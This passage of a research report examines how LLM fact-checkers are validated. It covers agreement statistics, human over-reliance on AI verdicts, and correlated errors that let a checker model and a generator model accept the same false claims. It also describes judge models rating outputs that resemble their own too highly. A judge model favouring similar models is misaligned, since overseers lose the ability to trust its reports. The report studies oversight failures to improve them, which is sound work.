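They agree on 90 claims. But each calls 90 percent of the claims supported, so if both had handed out their labels at random they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

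κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A checker that accepted every claim would also agree with this person 90 percent of the time, but its kappa would be 0. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) sets out the usual scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

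Kappa can also mislead, because it can be very low when one label is much more common than the other. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) calls it unreliable in such cases and uses Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the 100 claims above, AC1 is 0.88, so the same labels look mediocre by kappa and excellent by AC1. For oversight, looking directly at the rare label is more useful. The person thought 10 claims were unsupported, and the checker flagged only five of them.

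The choice of statistic also matters with real data. Two studies differ by about 15 percentage points in raw agreement between experts but by only 0.09 in kappa. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians graded models' answers, and pairs of them agreed 84.1 percent of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.61. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts checking atomic claims agreed 69 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.52.

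No agreement statistic measures accuracy. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) gives an example with 5,105 yes-or-no judgements, on which GPT-4.1 and both clinicians gave the same answer 66.2 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 could be either less or more accurate than the clinicians, given these data. If the shared answers were right and GPT-4.1 was wrong about everything else, it would be 66.2 percent accurate and the clinicians 87.6 percent. But GPT-4.1 could also have been right every time, which would make the clinicians 78.5 percent accurate.

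### Checkers compared with people

SAFE's developers tested it in 2024 against labels from the annotators whom Min and colleagues had paid to check biographies. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested SAFE again on 786 claims from biographies, with annotators who could use the whole web. OpenAI validated the grader it used for GPT-5. *VeriFact* (2025) tested a checker that compares summaries of patients' records with the records. Renault and colleagues (2026) compared the chatbot Grok with professional fact-checkers on 188 social media posts, as reported in *Fact-check? True!* (2026).

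| Checker | The people | Checker's agreement with them | Agreement among the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, 2024 | Paid annotators using Wikipedia | 72% | – |
| SAFE, tested by Zhao and colleagues | Majority of three annotators using the web | 84.5% | Kappa 0.77 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 grader | Not described | 75% | Not published |
| *VeriFact* | Clinicians | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Grok-3 | Three professional fact-checkers | 57.9% | 59.3% |

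SAFE's developers also reviewed 100 of the claims on which SAFE and the annotators disagreed, and judged SAFE right on 76. If that rate held for all the disputed claims, SAFE was right and the annotators wrong on about 21 percent of all claims. SAFE's overall accuracy also depends on how many of the agreed labels were correct, which the review didn't measure. At that rate, its accuracy would be 93 percent if all the agreed labels were correct, but 86 percent if a tenth of them were wrong.

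Some of the disputes probably arose because the annotators had to rely on Wikipedia while SAFE searched Google. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which correctly states that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't mention this, but the film's page does. SAFE did better when the annotators could search the web too, but the two tests used different claims, so the annotators' web access may not explain the whole difference.

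OpenAI's figure of 75 percent agreement is hard to interpret because the company doesn't say how many claims the grader and the humans each marked as wrong. If each marked half of them wrong, kappa would be 0.5. If each marked 10 percent wrong, which is close to the error rates OpenAI reports for its models, chance alone would produce 82 percent agreement, more than the grader achieved. The validation sample therefore probably contained more errors than ordinary answers do.

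OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. It doesn't report inspecting any agreements. The people judged only claims the grader had extracted, so the comparison couldn't reveal false statements the grader had failed to extract.

*VeriFact* concludes that its checker performs as well as individual clinicians, but the two figures in the table measure different things. The checker's 88.8 percent is agreement with reference labels, while the clinicians' 88.5 percent is agreement with one another. Two people who both make mistakes will usually disagree with each other more often than either is wrong. If two clinicians each judge 94 percent of claims correctly and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7 percent. A checker that judges 88.8 percent of claims correctly would then make nearly twice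 as many errors as either clinician.

The Grok comparison is fairer, because it measures how often a fact-checker agrees with Grok and how often with a colleague. Both rates were slightly under 60 percent. *@Grok Is This True?*, an earlier version of the study, was less favourable to Grok. On 100 posts, fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0 percent of the time, with Grok's public bot 54.5 percent and with Perplexity 57.7 percent. Versions of Grok accessed through the developer interface did better than the public bot, so the result depends on the version tested.

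Other studies use fact-checkers' published verdicts as the standard. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. The models did poorly on their own, and searching the web helped only moderately. Giving them PolitiFact's own summaries more than tripled their average F1 over the labels, but no such summary exists for a claim that nobody has checked.

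A dataset can accidentally include fact-checkers' own analysis in the evidence it gives a checker. Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, took the evidence for 2,982 claims from PolitiFact articles and had annotators remove the fact-checkers' commentary and any hints of the verdict. With that material removed, the average F1 of Gemma 2, a small Google model, fell from 0.59 to 0.20. Anyone comparing a checker with professional fact-checkers therefore has to keep the fact-checkers' articles out of the evidence.

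#### When the experts disagree

Experts can disagree even when they read the same documents. In *Decide less, communicate more*, five medical experts each judged the same five claims using the same abstracts. Their agreement stayed low even after several rounds of improvements to the task. Five claims are too few to show how common this is, but the result suggests that a single expert's label may be an unreliable standard.

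Some disagreement comes from unclear instructions. The two experts in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* agreed on 64 percent of claims in their first round and, after discussing their disagreements, on 72 percent in the second. A third doctor settled the rest. It would help if developers reported a checker's results separately for claims the experts agreed on without discussion, because a "wrong" verdict on a claim experts disagree on may not be an error.

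### Errors in the reference labels

When a checker disagrees with a dataset's label, the label may be wrong. Shukla and colleagues' checker breaks a claim into questions and answers them from supplied evidence. They gave three annotators 180 cases in which the checker's label differed from the dataset's. In 105 of them, all three annotators agreed with the checker.

At face value, most of the checker's apparent errors were errors in the dataset. However, the annotators also attributed the problem to the checker's questions in 14.29 percent of cases, its answers in 23.81 percent, its final labelling in 2.86 percent and insufficient evidence in 59.05 percent. These percentages give whole numbers of cases only if the total is 105, not 180. So the annotators seem to have found faults in the checker's work in 43 of the cases in which they agreed with it, and it isn't clear what they were agreeing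 to. They may have meant that the label fitted the incomplete evidence, which wouldn't make it true. Shukla and colleagues also don't say whether the annotators knew which label was the checker's.

Huang and colleagues found stronger evidence of label errors when they tested DeepFact-Eval, their document-reading checker, on 188 scientific claims from SciFact. It disagreed with the dataset's labels on 29 claims. For 12 of these, the supplied abstract didn't support the dataset's label. For instance, SciFact labels "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as true. The study behind the label found no convincing link between common variants of this gene and the disease, but it estimated, with wide uncertainty, that women with one rare mutation had about twice the odds of developing it.

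For the other 17 disputes, experts compared the dataset's explanation with the checker's without knowing which was which. They preferred the dataset's in six cases and the checker's in four, and couldn't decide in seven. The checker did much better on ExpertQA, a set of answers that specialists had graded. Experts relabelled 30 of the disputed sentences without seeing either label, and agreed with the checker on 28.

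So a good checker can lose many points to bad labels. But reviewing only the disputes can't lower its score, because a dispute settled in the checker's favour adds a correct answer and one settled against it changes nothing. Reviewers can find claims that the checker and the dataset both got wrong only if they review the agreements too. Huang and colleagues estimate that DeepFact-Eval's true accuracy on SciFact is 94.7 percent, up from 84.6. If 5 percent of the 159 agreed labels were wrong, the estimate would fall to about 90 percent.

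### Specialists as labelers and as auditors

An expert can audit a machine's verdicts and the reasons for them instead of labelling claims from scratch. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches using PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty, and AI research tools answered them with long reports. The students then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking and judged a sample of about 40 sentences from each.

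A quarter of the items were claims with known answers, which the researchers had hidden to test the students. They made the false ones by planting errors in sentences from the reports, such as swapping the findings of two papers or changing "one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells" to "one per 300". The true ones were narrow statements that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

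After working alone, the students audited three AI agents in turn. If an agent disagreed with the current label, it had to present evidence, and the student changed the label only if the agent's case was stronger than the case for the current label. The next agent started from the revised labels.

| Round | What the specialists audited | Known-answer claims correct | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
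|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | A general research agent (GPT-4.1) | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

Huang and colleagues count four rounds, but the students worked alone in one of them, so the rise to 90.9 percent took three audits. Together, the audits took about half as long as the original labelling.

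Because 120 of the 143 known-answer claims were false, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84 percent, compared with the students' 60.8 percent. The students got 56 claims wrong, and at most 23 of those could have been true claims that they rejected. So they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 planted errors, even though they were checking reports in their own field and their pay was at stake. The imbalance also makes their later improvement harder to interpret, since they would have scored higher just by becoming more suspicious.

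#### Deference and second looks

If the students had merely deferred to the first agent, they would have scored about 73 percent, which was the agent's own accuracy. They scored 80 percent. Converting Huang and colleagues' percentages into counts gives this breakdown of the first audit:

| Before the audit | Claims | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Student right, agent right | 64 | 64 |
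| Student wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Student right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Student wrong, agent wrong | 16 | 0 |

The students accepted most of the good corrections, and the agent misled them on only four claims. All 16 mistakes that the students and the agent shared were among the 28 errors that remained, because the agent challenged only labels it disagreed with.

The experiment doesn't establish that people are better at auditing than at labeling. It apparently had no comparison group that rechecked the same claims without an agent, so a second look alone might have produced some of the gain. The agents also supplied evidence the students hadn't found, and a list of sources without a verdict might have helped as much.

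When Huang and colleagues had AI agents audit one another, the auditor's labels were better than the audited agent's, even when the auditor was the weaker agent. So the benefit may come from having two cases to compare rather than from human skill at auditing. The safest conclusion is that a specialist and an independent challenger do better together than either does alone, at least when the specialist reaches a verdict first.

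### How verdicts affect the people who read them

The students were specialists with a strong incentive to be careful. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind instead tested crowd workers without special fact-checking skills, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. They scored the judgments against reference labels from high-quality raters. Individual workers judged 75.1 percent of sentences correctly, and an AI rater that searched the web judged 87.7 percent correctly.

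The AI rater was much less accurate when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right 60.5 percent of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3 percent. Using the workers' vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with these difficult sentences. Separate groups of workers saw different parts of its output.

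| What the workers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than unaided |

Showing workers everything helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong, so it produced no clear overall gain. Showing only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. When workers saw only the evidence and the researchers took a majority vote, people and AI together reached 91.3 percent accuracy. Showing workers two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor hurt.

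Seeing the checker's verdict can make readers more accurate on average but worse at catching the checker's mistakes. Suppose the verdict adds 15 points to their accuracy when the checker is right and subtracts 20 points when it is wrong. If the checker is right 95 percent of the time, readers gain about 13 points on average. They are still worse supervisors, because catching the checker's mistakes is the main reason to have a person review its work.

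With practice, workers from the same pool improved to 82.7 percent unaided in a later round, and seeing the evidence no longer helped. On the difficult sentences, seeing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence now lowered their overall accuracy. A display that helps new reviewers could therefore make experienced ones less accurate, so developers would need to retest it as reviewers improve.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found similar deference on questions where the model had low confidence. People who saw the model's two best candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong. Huang and colleagues' students gave up a correct label in only 4 of 23 cases (17 percent). The students had more expertise, but they had also recorded their own judgement before seeing the agent's. Jain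 and colleagues cite earlier research in which committing to an answer first in this way reduced over-reliance.

They also cite studies of convincing but wrong explanations. In one by Schmitt and colleagues (2024), written explanations helped non-experts detect disinformation, but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. Si and colleagues (2023) found that showing people retrieved passages avoided over-reliance. Explanations that argued both sides also reduced it, but made people more likely to reject correct advice.

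A person can also ignore a check. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 477 people asked a health chatbot a question and received a false answer. Participants found the answer more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Some saw a small warning icon, some could click a button to check the answer, and others had to click it before continuing.

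The warning alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked to verify. Nearly half of those with the option did so. Those who clicked may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the checking may not explain all the difference. Every participant received false information, so the experiment can't show whether the button would also have made people doubt true answers.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI fact-checks correct people's beliefs. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that AI fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional ones do. But when participants knew a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended partly on their political party. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't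 necessarily help people tell accurate headlines from inaccurate ones.

### A procedure for validating a checker

A developer can avoid most of these problems with a test along the following lines:

1. Sample claims at random from each verdict separately. Most claims are supported, so a single random sample would contain few of the others. Reviewers should also read some whole answers, to find false statements that the splitter never extracted.
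2. Have at least two qualified people label each claim without seeing the checker's verdict or each other's. They should be able to search for evidence as widely as the checker can. Publish how often they agree.
3. Hide known-answer claims among the rest to measure the reviewers' own mistakes. Score the true and false ones separately, so that someone who rejects everything doesn't appear accurate.
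4. Give each dispute to another expert, along with the evidence and reasoning from both sides. The expert shouldn't know which side is the machine.
5. Give a random sample of the agreements the same scrutiny as the disputes.
6. Calculate an error rate for each verdict instead of a single agreement figure.

Suppose a checker has labelled 10,000 claims, and the developer reviews 300 with each verdict.

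| Verdict | Claims | False claims in the sample of 300 | Estimated false claims in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 9,000 | 6 | 180 |
| Refuted | 600 | 240 | 480 |
| Not enough evidence | 400 | 90 | 120 |

The checker's "supported" verdicts are right 98 percent of the time, but it has accepted 180 of an estimated 780 false claims, or 23 percent. A fifth of its "refuted" verdicts are wrong, so deleting every refuted claim would remove about 120 true ones.

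The estimate for supported claims is uncertain because it is based on only six errors. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.7 to 4.3 percent, or about 65 to 390 accepted false claims. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 accepted claims is false, reviewers would need a much larger sample of about 3,000 accepted claims and would have to find no errors in it.

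## Errors that the checker and the generator share

Having people review thousands of accepted claims is expensive, so developers often use a second model instead. The second model's agreement makes a claim safer to accept only if the two models make different mistakes. When they make the same mistake, both accept a false claim and nobody looks at it again.

### How often two models accept the same false claim

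*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls this event *false agreement*. The rate of false agreement depends on the two models' error rates and on the correlation between their errors.

Suppose two models judge a set of false claims. Let *E*₁ be 1 when the first model wrongly accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define *E*₂ in the same way for the second model. The averages of *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the models' error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The product *E*₁*E*₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so the average of that product is the false-agreement rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance:

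false-agreement rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + cov(*E*₁, *E*₂).

The covariance is the error correlation *ρ* times the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which gives

false-agreement rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from the models' tendency to fail on the same claims. The table shows the results for two models that each accept 10 percent of false claims. The correlation of 0.26 is the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models from different families, and 0.36 is their average for models from the same family.

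| Error correlation | False claims that both models accept | Share of the first model's errors that the second repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 42% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 10% | 100% |

The last column matters most for oversight, because a checker mainly has to catch the errors its own generator makes. At a correlation of 0.36, a checker that misses 10 percent of false claims overall misses 42 percent of those the generator also gets wrong. A developer who tests the checker on false claims from other sources would therefore greatly overestimate how many of the generator's errors it catches.

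### Errors learned in training

Models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so they may pick up the same misconceptions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time; they would have matched a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

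Random choice is a weak baseline for how often two models should agree when both are wrong, because some wrong options seem plausible to people and models alike. These shared errors are still a problem for a supervisor, since both models can miss the same falsehood. Plausibility also doesn't easily explain the most extreme cases, such as two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, that chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed.

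More accurate models shared more of their errors. In the 71-model comparison, the rate of matching wrong answers was about 2 percentage points higher when two models had the same developer, and about 5 points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. Their similarity measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce and accounts for how much probability each model gives to each option. Similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

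Both studies tested models that are well over a year old on exam questions, so they can't establish that different models' errors are still becoming more alike. If they are, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

#### Judges that favour similar models

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to score its own output too highly when it acts as a judge. Goel and colleagues found that using a different model as the judge isn't enough to fix this. They had nine judges, which couldn't see the correct answers, grade 39 models' written answers to exam questions. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67 percent of a Llama model's. But the Llama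 model was more accurate, scoring 51 percent on the multiple-choice version of the questions, while the small Qwen model scored 41 percent.

Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key, so a wrong answer passed if the judge had made the same mistake. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions the judges had missed. A weak checker without evidence could therefore accept the errors it shares with a stronger generator and flag true claims that only the generator gets right. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates separately for each pairing of model and judge, using questions with known answers.

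### Fifteen models on the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues directly measured false agreement among 15 open-weight models from five families, with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters. Pairs of models judged the same claims from five datasets, giving 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. The claims included simple statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than fifty-two", common misconceptions, and statements about a supplied passage or film review.

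The researchers obtained each model's verdict on a claim in two ways. They asked the model whether the claim was true and recorded the probability it gave to "Yes". They also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. A *mass-mean* probe uses the difference between the average activity for true claims and for false claims, while a *logistic* probe uses logistic regression.

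A model's internal activations might indicate that a claim is false even when its answer doesn't, which would make probes that read those activations useful for oversight. With both methods set to accept the same share of claims, using mass-mean probes instead of the models' answers reduced the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. Almost all of this improvement came from the individual probes being more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers, and two probes disagreed on only about 40 percent of the claims that the more accurate one got wrong.

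#### Pairing different model families

Choosing a checker from a different family than the generator made surprisingly little difference.

| Probe | Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Mass-mean | False agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Error correlation | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Logistic | False agreement | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Errors were less correlated across model families than within them with both probes, but false agreement was only 0.9 percentage points lower with the mass-mean probe and no lower with the logistic probe. Part of the reason is that two families had only one model each, so those models, which were less accurate than average, appeared only in mixed-family pairs. Without them, the logistic probe's false agreement rate was 8.4 percent for both same-family and mixed-family pairs. The mass-mean probe's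 rate was still lower for mixed-family pairs, but the difference was no longer statistically clear when the researchers compared only models of similar size.

False agreement ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so a developer would do much better to measure the particular pair than to rely on model family.

Diversity might help a more accurate checker more than these results suggest. The mass-mean probes made errors on roughly a fifth of claims, so chance produced about half of the false agreement. If two models each accepted only 1 percent of false claims, nearly all their false agreement would come from correlation. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would then cut false agreement by 27 percent, compared with 9 percent in the mass-mean results. This assumes that using models from different families would lower the correlation as much for accurate models, and the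 findings of Kim and Goel and their colleagues give some reason to doubt that.

#### Finding shared errors without labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without that knowledge. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask both models about each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The share of pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*, because the rate of false agreement can't be lower.

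Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of opposing claims, one true and one false, such as the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in six of those 10 they both also accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10 percent, and the consistency floor is 6 percent.

In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Gorbett and colleagues call this a *flip*. A model that flips a pair is still consistent, so an analysis of unlabelled answers can't distinguish it from a model that got the pair right unless it makes further assumptions.

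The floor initially accounted for 71 to 98 percent of the false agreement in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. This was partly because many of the models answered yes too often and so gave contradictory answers. After the researchers corrected for this, the floor's share was 30 to 78 percent. For probes trained on both claims in each pair, the share was 5 to 77 percent. Training a model to be consistent can therefore lower the floor without removing the shared errors.

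On the three datasets with supplied text, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false after the same correction, though the lower bound was only 2 to 11 percent. Half the claims in these datasets were false, so in a chatbot answer with few errors, a much smaller share of the claims both models accept would be false.

### Nine judges, about two votes

If two models share too many errors, a developer might try a larger panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A claim checker's judge does a similar task when it compares a retrieved passage with a claim. The correct label for each pair was the majority choice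 of 100 people.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that *n* judges are worth:

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Adding more judges would barely help, because the result can never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time. In Kohli's simulation, independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94 percent. The best single judge scored 71.8 percent, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. However, a developer would need questions with known answers to identify the best judge.

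Agreement among all nine judges was also weaker evidence than it seemed. They gave the same label on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1 percent), whereas independent errors would have produced a rate of about 0.02 percent. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.46. Choosing the best judge from each family didn't help either, since those seven judges were worth only 1.93 independent votes. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60.

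Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so the majority label wasn't always the only reasonable answer. But on 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

People's errors seem to be more independent than models'. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Forecasting differs from checking settled facts, so the size of the gap may not carry over.

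### Errors from shared pages and missing claims

Two models trained on completely different data can still share an error if they read the same misleading page. A generator that searches the web may find a blog post that wrongly says Curie shared her 1911 Nobel Prize with Debierne. The checker's query contains the same names, so it may well retrieve the same post and count it as confirmation.

Shared evidence alone can cause two otherwise unrelated judges to make the same errors. Suppose each judge accepts 10 percent of false claims. For 3 percent of false claims, the search results repeat the error and both judges accept it. Their other errors are independent. Both judges would then accept the same 3.5 percent of false claims, compared with 1 percent if all their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors would be 0.28, about what Gorbett and colleagues found across model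 families.

If a model's mistake ends up on a website, a checker can also retrieve it as apparently independent evidence, even though nobody planted it to deceive. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that retrieval made models' output more diverse, but warned that model-written sources could erase this benefit. The full title of *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a related danger, that models' responses "collapse when retrieved documents are self-authored".

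An error can also go unflagged because the splitter never extracts the claim that contains it. Changing or adding judges can't help, because no judge receives the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson found that even Claimify left out about one in eight checkable details. If it omits false details as often as true ones, a judge that catches 90 percent of the false claims it receives will catch only 79 percent of the false claims in the answer. Adding a second judge with fully independent errors would raise this to 87 percent, but no number of judges could raise it above 88 percent. A second checker can catch the omitted errors only if it makes its own list of claims or reads the whole answer.

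### Whether retrieval makes errors more independent

Most of these studies tested models without retrieved evidence. In the studies by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues, models answered exam questions from memory. Gorbett and colleagues' models did the same on two of five datasets. The other tests supplied a short text, but not the mixed results of a search. The correlations in these studies may therefore be higher or lower than they would be for a checker that retrieves evidence.

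Retrieval can expose errors that the generator and the checker share. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives examples of a Qwen model judging answers from a smaller Qwen model. Without a search, the judge accepted a claim that Steve Carell had voiced a character and called it "a well-documented fact". It rejected the claim after a web search returned results naming Johnny Depp. It also accepted that Chad's flag was plain green, until a search pointed to Libya. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often retrieval exposes a shared error. The paper also describes mistakes that the search failed to correct.

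Retrieval can also make models' answers more alike. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026), retrieval increased agreement between the small model GPT-4.1 nano and every other model tested by about 15 to 25 percent. Accuracy also rose, and models that are right more often agree more often, so this doesn't show that their errors became more correlated. *DIVERGE* (2026) argues that models with retrieval underuse the variety in their sources when answering open-ended questions, because the underlying models tend to give similar answers anyway.

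Bad evidence can introduce errors. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), giving a model retrieved documents improved its verdicts on AVeriTeC but worsened them on ClimateCheck, compared with showing it only the claim. If the generator and checker use the same search tool, both may make these errors.

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of judges with evidence. For each of 300 AVeriTeC claims, they gave four open models the same mix of fact-checkers' notes and passages about other claims. They measured *error consistency*, which is 0 when two models' errors overlap only as much as their accuracy predicts and 1 when the errors fall on exactly the same claims. It was 0.78 between a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and a Gemma model of similar size, but only 0.52 between that Qwen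 model and a smaller Qwen model. Being from different families therefore didn't make the models' errors more independent, even though both had good evidence.

The large Qwen model and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Only 28 of Qwen's wrong verdicts weren't abstentions, so both models must have wrongly abstained on at least 87 of the 115. Those shared errors are less alarming because abstaining doesn't let false claims through.

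In the earlier comparison by Pavlíček and colleagues, the ten judges also tended to be cautious on the same claims. Of 215 claims that annotators had labelled supported or refuted, at least seven judges ended with "not enough evidence" on 26, and none did on 76. Incomplete evidence may explain some of that overlap.

None of these studies compares error correlation with and without retrieval for the same models and claims. Pavlíček and colleagues reran their 300 claims without the relevant notes, but the judges still received unrelated passages and mostly abstained, so the rerun didn't test their memory.

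A proper experiment would have pairs of models judge the same false claims from memory, then with shared search results, and then with separate sources. It should report accuracy and error correlation separately, because retrieval could reduce the number of errors the models share while making their remaining errors more correlated. Suppose retrieval lowered each model's error rate from 20 to 5 percent but raised their error correlation from 0.3 to 0.6. The share of false claims that both models accept would fall from 8.8 to 3.1 percent, but the second model would accept 62 percent of the false claims that the first accepted, up from 44 percent.

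The checker and the generator seem likely to share some errors when both search the same web. Retrieval should correct many mistakes they learned in training, but the evidence on those that remain will often be missing or misleading.

### Reducing and measuring shared errors

#### A different model or different sources

A checker from another model family is easy to try, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a second stage in which one model audits quotations for and against each claim. If the audit reaches a verdict, that verdict replaces the judge's. Among claims that the large Qwen judge got wrong and the audit decided, the new verdict was also wrong in 32 of 59 cases (54%) with a Gemma auditor and in 24 of 52 (46%) with the same Qwen model as auditor. The difference could be due to chance, but these results show no benefit from changing families.

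The combination that used the smaller Qwen model as auditor had the errors that differed most from the large Qwen judge's. It raised the number of correct verdicts from 156 to 186 out of 300. However, the smaller Qwen model also got 186 right when it judged the claims alone, so in this case choosing a better judge worked as well as combining two.

Different sources should help more with errors that come from shared pages. The checker could ignore every page that the generator read or cited, or start with primary sources such as the Nobel Prize website. In the made-up example with two judges, unrelated sources would bring false agreement from 3.5 percent back to 1 percent. In practice, many websites copy from one another, so a different search engine may not provide independent evidence.

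Accuracy also depends on the quality of the sources. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, replacing retrieved documents with evidence chosen by annotators improved models' accuracy by 14 to 22 points. Restricting the sources could lose some of that benefit if it excludes the best page.

#### Contradiction checks

A checker can test each claim and its opposite, and flag any claim for which it accepts both. This method needs no labels, but it catches only inconsistent mistakes. If the generator and the checker have both wrongly learned that Marie Curie shared the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, the checker will accept that claim and reject "Curie did not share the 1911 prize". Because its two answers are consistent, the method will miss the error.

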